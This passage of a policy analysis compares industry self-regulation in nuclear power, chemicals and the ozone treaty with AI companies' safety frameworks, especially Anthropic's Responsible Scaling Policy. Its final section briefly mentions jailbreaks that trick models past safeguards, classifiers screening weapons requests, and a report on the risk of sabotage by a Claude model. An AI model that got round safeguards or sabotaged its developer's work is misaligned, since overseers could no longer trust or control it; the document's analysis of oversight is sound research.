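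Trout proposes a law requiring developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a mutual insurer they would own together. They would pay premiums from the start, which would avoid the weakness of the 1975 scheme. He works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in the conclusion. Peach Bottom is also a reason for caution, because mutual insurance did not make its managers listen.

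The biggest difference from nuclear power is that AI developers can win a careless competitor's customers. Most reactor owners were local monopolies in INPO's early years. A utility in Ohio could not win Philadelphia Electric's customers, so a public backlash could only hurt it. Suppose instead that four AI developers each have a quarter of the market, and one has an accident and loses all its business. If total demand falls by 10%, the other three share the remaining 90%, and each grows from 25% of the old market to 30%. They lose business only if total demand falls by more than 25%, the share of the company that had the accident.

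The argument is therefore much stronger for some accidents than for others. An attack that led the government to halt all new models would hurt every developer, but if one company's chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, its rivals might well gain. Trout thinks consumers can judge the everyday reliability of competing products fairly well, and his case rests on rare, severe accidents. He acknowledges that none had yet happened in AI, so there is no direct evidence of how the damage would be shared.

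Competition may do harm in AI even if Hausman's result suggests that it did none in nuclear power. Independent power producers all sell the same product, so one that closes a reactor for repairs can sell electricity again when it reopens, whereas an AI developer that spends six weeks on tests may lose customers for good. Taylor and Wolak also note that regulated revenues limited what a reactor owner could gain by taking risks, and AI developers face no such limit.

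Safety work at a reactor also often paid for itself, since a plant with fewer unplanned outages has more electricity to sell. Testing whether an AI model could help make a virus does not obviously improve the product. It also gives inspectors nothing comparable to scrams (emergency reactor shutdowns), which happened often enough for INPO and the NRC to see whether a plant was improving without waiting for a disaster.

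Governments may also come to see AI as they see banking, as an industry too important to let fail. Trout observes that American administrations of both parties increasingly treat the AI industry as critical to the economy and national security. If developers expect a rescue after a disaster, they have less reason to fear a shutdown and so less reason to police one another.

Inspections between competing AI developers would also be awkward. Reactors use a few well-known designs, so a visiting engineer could learn little that would hurt the host. The oil spill commission expected oil companies to worry about trade secrets and antitrust law, and both worries apply at least as strongly to AI. But the commission noted that the nuclear industry had also been fragmented before Three Mile Island, so the lack of unity among AI developers today does not rule out cooperation. The standards body that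 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning may show whether they can cooperate without a disaster first.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Hatz argues that these comparisons can be useful even where the two fields differ, partly because they show what is unlikely to work. INPO's history suggests that a shared reputation alone would be a weak foundation for an AI regime, and that someone outside the industry would need the power to stop a developer.

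### The four questions

1. Who gained a reason to defend the rules? Owners of well-run plants did, because they paid lower premiums and had the most to lose from a badly run one. NEIL's claims depended on how well its members ran their plants, and by 2011 INPO had about 400 staff whose jobs depended on it.

2. Did that reason come from the institution or from outside it? Both. The fear of another accident came from outside, and so did the threat of regulation. The grades, the lower premiums and the exchange of engineers came from INPO and its link with NEIL. Since the outside pressure never lifted, nobody knows whether the inside reasons would have been enough. INPO does at least have outside inspectors, which the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme lacked for many years.

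3. Did the support hold when compliance became costly? Mostly. Other utilities sent executives to advise on Peach Bottom, and INPO kept up its criticism of a paying member until the company's president resigned. But the company itself resisted for years, and gave way only after the NRC had closed the plant.

4. Who had no stake? People living near the plants had the most to fear, but they had no vote in INPO and could not see its grades. Pennsylvania's utility commissioner complained in 1988 that the NRC's chairman, two of Philadelphia Electric's senior nuclear managers and its newest director were all former admirals of the nuclear navy. INPO's first head was one too, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*. That background may have helped to spread strict habits, but it gave outsiders a reason to doubt that the inspectors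 were independent. Foreign operators were outside the regime as well. The Chernobyl accident of 1986 strengthened opposition to nuclear power far beyond the Soviet Union, and INPO had no authority over Soviet reactors.

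## The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

Chemical companies also learned in the 1980s that one company's accident could damage all of them, but they responded with a much gentler regime than INPO. In 1984 a chemical release from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and other chemical companies' shares fell too. The industry promised to improve its environmental and safety record through a programme called Responsible Care. The programme still exists, and researchers have used American pollution records to check whether its members kept the promise.

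### Origins in Canada and the United States

The idea for Responsible Care came from Canada and predates the Bhopal disaster. In the early 1980s Dow Canada surveyed people living at different distances from its plants. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop (2004) recount in *Responsible Care* that people within six kilometres had specific opinions about Dow, while people further away judged it by the industry as a whole. Running its own plants well therefore did little for Dow's public image.

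The Canadian Chemical Producers' Association wrote a one-page statement of good intentions in 1979. A dozen members agreed to sign it in 1983, but several others balked, partly because their lawyers feared that a judge might hold them to it after an accident. After Bhopal, the association made signing a condition of membership. It then developed six codes of practice with 152 elements, advised by a panel of outside experts, environmental advocates and labour advocates.

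The American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted its own version of Responsible Care in October 1989. The share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. All the association's members, about 180 companies by the late 1990s, had to accept ten principles and six codes with over 100 management practices. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) points out that the codes specified what a company had to set up but not how much it had to achieve. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", which a company could meet by using less paper in its offices.

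Each company assessed its own progress once a year. Until 1996, only the consultant who added up the results knew how each member was doing, according to Nash (2002), in *Industry Codes of Practice*. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it never did.

This leniency was understandable. A trade association depends on its members' fees, and a company that feels harassed can resign and still benefit from much of the association's lobbying. Executives of member companies sat on the board. Antitrust law also limits how far competitors may punish one another. The chemical association had no equivalent of the insurer and federal regulator that backed INPO.

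### Did members pollute less?

Since 1987 American factories above a certain size have had to report their emissions of toxic chemicals to the federal government. King and Lenox used these reports for 1987–96, covering 3,606 facilities that belonged to about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with the amount expected for its size and branch of the industry. The sample had 130 Responsible Care members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. These were mostly large companies, so they owned about a third of the facilities.

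Companies that were dirtier than others in their branch of the industry were more likely to be members of Responsible Care, as were companies in dirtier branches. Members cut their emissions no faster than non-members. They improved more slowly in the simpler statistical model, but the gap was no longer statistically significant in a stricter model that removes fixed differences between companies. However, the stricter model's estimate depends only on the few companies that joined or left during the period.

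Toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half. After 1990 the average non-member's yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, compared with only about 2 for the average member. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have redirected outside pressure onto non-members, which would mean it helped to reduce pollution at companies that had not joined.

This kind of comparison can mislead if the companies that joined had unusually difficult pollution problems. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to remove this bias in data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. They looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant being studied. An earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives an example. If local pressure makes Dow clean up a plant in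 New Jersey, joining becomes cheaper for the whole company. If Dow then joins, its Louisiana plant also becomes a member's plant, although nothing in Louisiana has changed.

They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants owned by non-members. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset roughly four years of that decline. The method assumes that cleaner techniques do not spread from New Jersey to Louisiana. If they did, membership would look better than it was, so such spread can't easily explain the estimated increase. The exact figure is less certain, because the earlier version used a smaller sample and mostly found no difference. Neither version found that membership reduced pollution on average.

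### Why the dirtiest companies gain most

Economists use the term adverse selection for an arrangement that attracts the participants who will harm it most. Suppose half of a programme's members are clean companies that outsiders would rate 8 out of 10 if they knew the facts, and the other half are dirty companies they would rate 2. Outsiders can't tell the members apart, so they rate every member 5. Sharing the programme's name therefore raises the dirty companies' rating by three points and lowers the clean companies' rating by the same amount. If half of the clean companies left, the average would fall to 4, and the remaining clean companies would have even less reason to stay.

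Dirty companies had another reason to join. After an accident, a company could cite its membership as evidence that it had followed accepted practice and had not been negligent. This protection could also give members less reason to take care, a problem known as moral hazard. The early programme lacked the inspections and penalties that deter cheating in the worked model, and companies assessed themselves, so they could easily hide violations.

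Yet King and Lenox found no sign that clean companies were leaving, or that dirty companies were rushing to join after 1990. One likely reason is that a clean company would not have earned its 8 by leaving, since Dow's survey suggests that most people would have kept judging it by the industry. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, adds that the industry's reputation affects large companies such as Dow and DuPont so much that they gain from supporting the programme even while others free ride. The selection problem therefore seems to have arisen mainly at the start, and it did not cause the programme to unravel.

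Expulsion may prevent adverse selection. Lenox summarises a 2003 study in which he and Nash compared four trade association programmes, using data on more than 4,000 companies in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. More polluting companies tended to join at least one programme, while cleaner ones tended to join another. The programmes that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members who broke the rules. Four programmes are too few to show that expulsion was the reason, and Lenox presents this explanation as speculation, but it fits the theory well.

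### Outside audits

The American association introduced optional reviews in the 1990s, and about half of its members had been reviewed by July 2000. A team of industry managers and outsiders, including someone from the community, checked, for example, whether a company had a plan for transport accidents, but not whether the plan worked. The company owned the report and decided who could see it.

In 2002 the association announced a stricter system. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) describes why the old one was losing support. Laws and regulations covered 13% of the programme's original activities in 1988 but 75% by 2002, so membership no longer distinguished a company from its competitors. From 2005 members had to hire independent auditors, complete their first audits by the end of 2007 and renew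 their certificates every three years. They could choose a certificate that also met ISO 14001, an international environmental management standard that Ford and General Motors had begun to demand of their suppliers.

Looking back in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report crediting his and Lenox's research with directly helping the programme achieve its promise. Later studies are less encouraging. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, used data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 to compare the change in emissions after 2005 at members' plants with the change at other plants, and found no statistically discernible effect of certification. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation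 of accidents*, made the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 facilities and also found no significant effect.

These results don't prove that outside audits are useless. Many members had already been through the optional review, and by 2005 the law required most of the original activities from everyone, which left less for an audit to add. The auditors also checked whether a company had a system for setting and pursuing goals, but the programme didn't require any particular level of emissions. Detecting more violations does little for safety if the rule that inspectors check is only loosely connected to the harm.

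### What emissions data miss

The best evidence for the programme comes from two economists who also found that it raised pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001. Their main estimate is that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. A second method, which compares members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, puts the reduction at only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or very roughly 15%. Both estimates suggest that membership reduced accidents, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

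The combination of fewer accidents and more pollution makes sense if members were mainly protecting their shared reputation, since an explosion makes the news and routine emissions usually don't. King and Lenox make the related point that, unlike fishermen, who lose the fish if they overfish, chemical companies are hurt by their pollution only to the extent that it damages the industry's reputation. A trade association can protect that reputation by working on public perception instead of on the pollution.

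In interviews, companies also reported changes that emissions data would not show. Nash describes a 1995 study of 16 medium-sized companies. Some said Responsible Care had hardly affected them, while others called it a whole new way of thinking. But nearly all had involved their employees more in local community relations, and all 16 had begun to audit the safety of the firms that transported their chemicals. A few had stopped using distributors that fell short.

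This pressure helped create a stricter regime among the distributors. They were tired of separate inspections by each supplier, so in 1998 their association made independent audits compulsory, and it expelled nine companies that refused them. Chemical manufacturers were apparently much more willing to discipline the firms they did business with than to discipline one another. An AI scheme might similarly get more enforcement from large customers than from rival developers.

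Canada's version was tougher than the early American one. The Canadian association made members publish emissions data from 1993, introduced outside verification in 1994, and asked one company to leave for not doing the required public outreach. Members' emissions, excluding carbon dioxide, fell by 63% between 1992 and 1999. Moffet and colleagues acknowledge that laws and government programmes contributed to the fall, and there is no comparison with non-members. But they report that members and outsiders credited Responsible Care with getting cuts from all the companies, not just a few leaders.

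### Survival is not success

Companies in 73 countries and 96 of the world's 100 largest chemical producers now take part in the programme, according to *Responsible Care*, from the Canadian industry association CIAC. Growth in membership does not by itself show that the programme is succeeding. American membership also grew between 1990 and 1996, when members were cutting their emissions no faster than non-members.

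The programme could survive without working because most of what members got from it did not depend on cleaner plants. They got legal protection, a better shared public image, and the association's lobbying. The early rules also required little of companies that did not want to change, so few members had a reason to leave. The programme's long life is evidence that members found it worth keeping, but almost no evidence of whether it made anyone safer.

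Judging whether Responsible Care changed its members' behaviour requires knowing what they would have done without it. King and Lenox could estimate this only because the law also required non-members to report their emissions, and they warn that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. AI is probably one of them at present. If developers publish test results only when they belong to a testing scheme, nobody can tell whether the scheme changed their behaviour.

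### The four questions

1. Who gained a reason to defend the rules? Large companies with well-known names did, because they suffered most from the industry's bad reputation. So did companies with poor records, which gained legal cover and respectability. The second group had a reason to defend the programme's existence but not to make it stricter.

2. Did that reason come from the institution or from outside it? At first it came mostly from outside, from Bhopal, hostile opinion polls and the threat of regulation. The programme itself added the legal cover and, later, a certificate that some customers wanted. When the law caught up with the codes, support weakened until the association redesigned the programme.

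3. Did the support hold when compliance became costly? Only partly. For years the American programme hardly tested it. In 1996 the association began to identify lagging members to a committee of its board and urge them to do more, and some reportedly resigned. The accident figures suggest that many others did make real efforts.

4. Who had no stake? Most of the smaller American companies never joined, and the public rarely knew their names. People living near the plants had some voice through community panels and the review teams, but they could not punish a company that ignored them. Many of the national programmes in developing countries had no outside checks as late as 2000, although Bhopal itself had shown how much damage a plant in a poorer country could do.

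## The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer

While American chemical companies were adopting the mild codes of Responsible Care, some of them also accepted a treaty that would eliminate one of their best-known products. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) cooled refrigerators, propelled aerosol sprays, expanded insulating foam and cleaned circuit boards. They don't burn and are barely toxic. But in 1974 two chemists suggested that CFCs rise into the stratosphere, where they release chlorine that destroys the ozone shielding the earth from ultraviolet light. Thinner ozone would mean more skin cancer and cataracts.

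The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required rich countries to halve their production and consumption of the five main CFCs by 1998. In 1990 the members agreed to phase them out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996. Dugoua (2023) calculates in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* that production and consumption fell by more than 80% within a decade. According to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*, only 46 countries ratified the treaty at first, but they included the main producers, and every country had joined by 2009.

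### Trade with outsiders

A country that stayed out of the treaty would still get a thicker ozone layer, and it might also attract CFC factories from countries that had joined. Barrett (2005), in *Environment and Statecraft*, argues that treaties on such problems have to change states' incentives so that cooperating is in their interest. The Montreal Protocol did this partly by restricting trade. From 1 January 1990, Article 4 required members to ban imports of the original controlled chemicals from non-members. Members also restricted trade in products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators.

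A simplified version of a model Barrett published in 2016 shows how the trade ban could lead the remaining countries to join once enough others had. Suppose there are 100 equal countries, and each gains 1 from trading CFC goods with each of the others. Joining costs a country 20, after subtracting what it gains from its own cuts. Under the ban, members and non-members can't trade these goods with each other, so a country loses its trade with every country that makes the opposite choice.

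If 59 others have joined, joining costs a country 60, which is 20 plus its trade with the 40 outsiders. Staying out costs only 59. Once 60 others have joined, joining costs 59 and staying out costs 60, so the country joins, and the next country has an even stronger reason to follow. This threshold is like the coverage threshold in the worked model, except that here outsiders lose as membership grows. Real countries are unequal, and the Montreal Protocol's early members had a much larger share of the trade than their share of the world's countries.

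Sanctions often fail because they also hurt the countries imposing them. Barrett's *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (Policy Exchange, 2009) explains why the protocol's threat to restrict trade with non-members was credible. Members worried that production would move abroad, so shutting out foreign CFCs was in their own interest. They never had to carry out the threat. Negotiators had also planned to ban products made using CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards, until experts judged this impracticable.

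A threat that nobody carries out leaves little direct evidence of its effect. In *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, Wagner (2016) used ratification dates to estimate whether each country's decision sped up or delayed the others'. According to Dugoua's summary, Wagner argued that the trade measures promoted full participation. That fits the theory, but participation may also have grown because members began to pay poorer countries' costs and substitutes became cheaper in the same period.

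### Paying for poorer countries to switch

Rich countries consumed more than 80% of CFCs in the 1980s, but developing countries' consumption was growing quickly. India planned to expand its production and at first resisted joining the protocol, as Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* recounts. Developing countries pointed out that they had done little to cause the problem.

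In 1990 the members created a fund through which rich countries pay developing countries' "agreed incremental costs" of compliance, meaning the extra cost of doing without the controlled chemicals. By 2009 rich countries had contributed over $2.5 billion. Developing countries also got later deadlines but had to reach the same end point. In the 100-country example, where compliance costs each country 20, a fund that covered the whole cost would lower the threshold from 60 other members to 50.

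The fund and the trade ban worked better together than either would have alone. The fund left a poor country no worse off for joining than if there had been no treaty, and the ban made it worse off for staying out. Barrett adds that compensation made the sanctions look fair. The bargain still favoured rich countries' companies, which kept control of the new technology because the treaty did not force them to license it.

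### Engineers as assessors

Governments could not easily tell how fast industry could give up CFCs, and the companies that knew had a reason to exaggerate the difficulty. The treaty set up expert panels to help with this problem. Its technology panel includes engineers from the industries concerned, as well as people from standards bodies and regulators. Members are supposed to act as technical experts, not as representatives of their employers.

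*The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005) describes two of the panel's reports to governments. In 1989 the panel reported that the world could cut the five CFCs by over 95% by 2000, when the treaty required only a 50% cut. In 1991 it predicted that consumption would fall to half its 1986 level by 1992, three years ahead of the revised schedule, and that almost all consumption could end between 1995 and 1997. The members tightened the rules after each report.

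They could do this quickly because the treaty lets them adjust the cuts for a listed chemical without negotiating or ratifying a new one. If they cannot reach consensus, a qualified majority can adopt an adjustment that binds everyone. In 1997 the OECD counted this progressive tightening among the treaty's main innovations in international law. Adding a new chemical is slower because it takes an amendment that each country has to ratify. The current text of the *Montreal Protocol* (1987) has separate articles for several chemicals added later, including methyl bromide and hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs).

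The panels also gave companies a reason to innovate. A company that developed a workable substitute could expect the panel to notice and the members to ban the chemical it replaced. The ban would create a market for the substitute. Barrett sees this feedback as a critical part of the process.

An arrangement like this is open to capture, and the treatment of hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) gives some grounds for suspicion. HCFCs damage ozone less than CFCs do, and producers had invested heavily in them as temporary replacements. In 1995 the panel found that phasing them out by 2015 was technically feasible but would be unjustifiably expensive, since existing cooling equipment would last much longer. The members chose 2020, with ten more years for servicing old machines. Environmental groups complained that the decision reflected industry's needs. Their explanation is plausible, but so is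 the panel's, because the equipment did last a long time.

Competition between companies limited how far industry could capture the panels on CFCs. The electronics industry had insisted that it needed CFC-113 to clean circuit boards. Then AT&T and Petroferm announced in 1988 that a naturally derived product could do the job, and other manufacturers found ways to skip the cleaning. World consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992. After that, if an engineer had told the panel that replacement was impossible, a rival's factory would have been evidence against the claim. A shared evaluation body for AI, such as the international network of government testers, would benefit from the same check if one developer could demonstrate a safeguard that others called unworkable.

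### How DuPont changed sides

DuPont was the world's largest CFC producer, with about a quarter of global capacity in the mid-1970s. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, follow its policy over two decades. At first the company paid for research, asked Congress to wait for the results, and warned that the industries involved employed 200,000 Americans. But consumers turned against aerosol sprays, and the United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978. This left American producers with too many factories, and the inflation-adjusted price of CFCs stayed flat for more than a decade.

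DuPont's scientists had identified several replacements for CFCs by the late 1970s, but all of them were too toxic or too costly. The company stopped funding the work in the early 1980s. Customers would not pay more for a substitute while they could still buy CFCs, so DuPont had nothing to gain by inventing one.

In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The next year two DuPont scientists calculated that continued growth in CFC production would cause significant ozone loss under almost every scenario they tested. One of them and the head of the industry's lobbying group also thought strict American regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted. In September 1986 DuPont publicly supported an international limit on CFCs.

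DuPont had a commercial reason too. It expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of ordinary CFCs, and they were hard enough to make that few rivals could compete. Most buyers would barely notice the higher price, since the gas was a small part of the cost of a refrigerator. Only government action could create this market. An international rule suited DuPont better than an American one, which would have left its European competitors free to keep selling CFCs.

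In March 1988 a scientific panel reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. Within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs entirely. A DuPont official told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effect that week. This may well be true, but Maxwell and Briscoe argue that management had effectively made the decision in 1986. Germany's Hoechst followed in stages and in 1989 set itself a deadline of 1995.

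Once DuPont had committed to substitutes, it wanted faster rules, and in 1991 its executives urged the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency to speed up the phase-out. This is a very clear example of a regime creating a constituency. But DuPont's support had limits, and it lobbied hard to protect HCFCs. It also misjudged the market, and lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business when the electronics firms moved away from CFC-113.

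### How much did the treaty cause?

Several things would have reduced CFC use without any treaty. The American aerosol ban came nine years before the Protocol, and the threat of further American rules influenced DuPont before the Protocol was signed. New scientific findings in 1988 prompted the company's second shift. Some observers' theory that expiring patents made DuPont willing to abandon CFCs is weak, because the company had sold CFCs since the 1930s and the original patents must have run out long before. DuPont officials also denied it to Maxwell and Briscoe.

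The treaty appears to have increased work on CFC substitutes, contrary to the more serious objection that substitutes were already available and the treaty merely formalized what industry was about to do. Dugoua counted American patents and scientific articles that mentioned 14 promising substitutes. The counts were low and flat before 1987 and then climbed. A comparison with other industrial chemicals used in similar ways suggests that the treaty raised patenting on the substitutes by about 400%. The estimate is about 135% with a second statistical method.

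Patents rose gradually after the treaty was signed, and the increase became statistically significant only in 1989. If companies had been hiding finished inventions until the signing, patents should have jumped immediately afterwards. Chemists had known of the substitute molecules for decades but still had to learn how toxic they were and how to use them in real equipment. Consumer pressure doesn't seem to explain the rise either, since patents grew about as much for substitutes that never went into consumer appliances.

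The treaty's effect is harder to separate from that of the threat of American regulation, which would have favoured the same molecules. DuPont had also revived its research programme in 1986, before the treaty was signed. So the treaty probably caused much of the 400% surge in research, but not all of it.

Falkner gives another reason not to give the treaty all the credit. The same rules covered every industry that used the five CFCs, yet the industries responded very differently. European aerosol makers switched within a few years, while refrigeration and air conditioning used more ozone-depleting chemicals in 1990 than in 1985. Refrigerator makers depended on the chemical companies for their technology and waited for them to supply a replacement.

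Dugoua's explanation of the treaty's growth is the most useful for AI. The first cuts were modest enough for governments to accept but binding enough to make companies invest in alternatives to CFCs. That investment lowered the cost of further cuts, so governments could then agree to cuts that would not have been feasible in 1987. In Greif and Laitin's terms, the cost of doing without CFCs was a quasi-parameter, which the treaty gradually changed in a way that reinforced the treaty.

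### The return of CFC-11

By 2010 the treaty had banned CFC production everywhere, apart from a few exempted uses. Scientists kept measuring the gases. From about 2013 the concentration of CFC-11, once widely used to make foam, fell more slowly than it should have. In 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) reported that somebody was probably making it again.

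NOAA's *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol* reports that emissions in 2014–16 were more than 13,000 tonnes a year above their 2002–12 average, a rise of about 25%. NOAA and a separate international monitoring network then traced at least 40 to 60% of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, which left perhaps half of it without a confirmed source.

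China's environment ministry disputed the findings but agreed to set up a monitoring network and raise the penalties for illegal production, according to HVAC&R News' *Has China halted illegal production of CFC-11?*. Global CFC-11 emissions then fell by 26% in one year, from about 70,000 tonnes in 2018 to 52,000 in 2019, as Montzka, Dutton, Portmann and colleagues (2021) reported in *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*. This returned emissions to roughly their level before 2012.

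CIRES, a research institute in Colorado, described the episode as the first known substantive violation of the treaty. Montzka said the treaty appeared to have passed a major test. That seems fair, but detection took about five years, and it came from scientists sampling the air, since a country's official reports don't include factories it doesn't know about or doesn't admit to. In the worked model's terms, the chance of detection, *p*, was high only because people outside the treaty's reporting system had kept checking after the problem seemed to be solved.

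### What frontier AI may lack

*On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* lists features that made ozone an easier problem than it looks. The harm was easy to explain, scientists agreed on the cause, reasonable substitutes existed, and for most countries the benefits of acting outweighed the costs. AI differs on most of these, and four differences between AI and CFCs especially affect whether a regime could build its own support.

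AI has no cheap, safe substitute that does the same job. A refrigerator works just as well with another gas, but the skill in biology that makes a model useful to a drug company may also make it useful to someone building a weapon, so a developer can't just replace the dangerous part. Better safeguards are the closest thing to a substitute. If customers or governments demanded them, a developer that was good at making them might come to favour strict rules, as DuPont did.

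CFCs mix through the whole atmosphere, so instruments at a few remote sites can reveal cheating anywhere in the world. Unsafe AI development produces no emissions that anyone can measure from a distance. Outsiders can count chips and see large data centres, but they can't tell from these whether a developer tested its model properly.

Like the CFC industry, frontier AI has few leading producers, but they would find it harder to switch to other products. CFCs brought in only 2% of DuPont's revenue in 1987, and about 0.5% of Hoechst's, while OpenAI and Anthropic sell little except access to their models. They could probably accept rules on how they build and release models, but a rule that stopped them from selling frontier models would threaten their whole business.

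Trade measures would also be harder to use with AI. Governments expect AI to give them power over their rivals, which no country expected from making more CFCs, so a large group of countries might stay out together. In the 100-country example, if 45 stayed out, none of them would have a reason to join alone, and each of the 55 members would do better by leaving.

### The four questions

1. Who gained a reason to defend the rules? The large chemical companies did, because the rules created a market for their substitutes and shut out cheaper CFCs. Developing countries' governments gained access to the fund, and would have lost it, along with some of their trade, by leaving.

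2. Did that reason come from the institution or from outside it? The first push came from outside, through the ozone hole and the threat of American regulation. The treaty then supplied the trade ban, the fund and much of the market for substitutes. Of the three older regimes, it has the best evidence of having created its own support.

3. Did the support hold when compliance became costly? Mostly. When Russia threatened to break the rules in the 1990s, an implicit threat of trade restrictions was enough to keep it in the regime. China acted against illegal CFC-11 even while disputing the evidence. But the American government asked DuPont to keep making CFCs for an extra year when car owners faced higher repair bills, and producers won long delays for HCFCs.

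4. Who had no stake? Small producers did, especially in developing countries, because they could not compete in the market for substitutes. Whoever made the illegal CFC-11 plainly had no stake either. People harmed by climate change had little voice in the early choice of substitutes, and HFCs, which spare the ozone layer, turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. The members later agreed to phase them down in the Kigali Amendment, which the Institute of Directors' *How to Enforce Climate Agreements with Trade Measures* describes as using the same kind of trade measure to draw countries in.

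## Company safety frameworks after Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Countries that left the Montreal Protocol stood to lose trade and money, but a company that weakens its own safety policy faces no comparable penalty, because it wrote the policy and can rewrite it. Anthropic nevertheless hoped that its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), published in September 2023, would give both the company and its rivals new reasons to be careful. After three years, there is enough evidence to assess how far it did so.

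### Four predictions

The RSP dealt with dangers that did not exist yet. Anthropic promised to adopt stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of capability, such as enough skill in biology to help someone build a weapon. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL), and it defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. It also promised to pause training or delay release if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time.

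Anthropic (2026), announcing the policy's third version, described four hopes behind this design. The first was that the policy would act as an "internal forcing function", leading staff to treat safeguards as a requirement for launching a model and so build them faster. The second was a "race to the top", in which other companies would adopt similar policies that might later become industry standards or laws. The third was that when a model reached a threshold, the evidence would help persuade other companies and governments that the danger was real. The fourth was that governments would by then be ready to help with safeguards that no company could manage alone, such as stopping other states from stealing its models.

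Each hope amounts to a prediction that the policy would build its own support. The last two mattered most. An if-then promise requires very little until the condition comes true, and Anthropic expected compliance to become much more demanding at the higher levels. In the worked model's terms, it was betting that coverage, *c*, would rise before the cost of compliance, *C*, did.

### The forcing function inside Anthropic

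The first prediction came true for ASL-3, which Anthropic activated in May 2025. The safeguards include classifiers, separate AI systems that screen users' requests and the model's answers for help with chemical or biological weapons. Karnofsky (2026), who helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and later led the rewriting of Anthropic's, describes the work in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the company's products, somebody had to rule on customers who wanted exemptions, and partners that offered Anthropic's models on other platforms had to run the same filters. Many of these people had other priorities. Karnofsky believes that without something like the RSP, the company's models would not have become as resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. He is unsure whether the result was worth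 the effort.

Anthropic published a report on why it believed it met the ASL-3 standard. Karnofsky says that when staff later proposed changing a filter, people often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next report. This is a small example of how a safety rule can lead to practices that make the rule harder to abandon.

Security went less well. Staff disagreed about whether ASL-3 required the company to stop even its own skilled engineers from stealing a model. In the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic settled the question by amending a footnote to exclude sophisticated insiders from the requirement.

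At the next level, the forcing function began to discourage honest testing. Most people took ASL-4 and ASL-5 to require protecting models from state-backed hackers. Karnofsky saw no way to do that in time without pausing, possibly for years, and he did not think Anthropic should pause while others carried on. Declaring that a model had crossed the capability threshold would therefore have badly damaged the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he does not think the company made unreasonable judgments.

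The evidence was uncertain enough for such pressure to affect how it was interpreted. By February 2026, most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had become too easy for Claude Opus 4.6. According to *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by the non-profit evaluator METR, the company's finding that the model could not easily do an entry-level researcher's job rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic conceded that month that it was increasingly hard to rule out that the model had reached the threshold, and it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway.

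When a company tests its own models, the chance of detection, *p*, depends on the size of the sanction, *F*, although the worked model treats them as independent. A company that is unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold will probably declare it if doing so means a week of paperwork, but it has a strong reason to look for one more test if declaring means a year without new products. A harsher self-imposed penalty can therefore reduce deterrence by making detection less likely.

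### The race to the top

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a paper by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, counts 11 other companies that have now done so. Anthropic's example was only one cause. The major American developers also promised governments at a 2024 summit in Seoul that they would maintain such frameworks, and several laws now require them.

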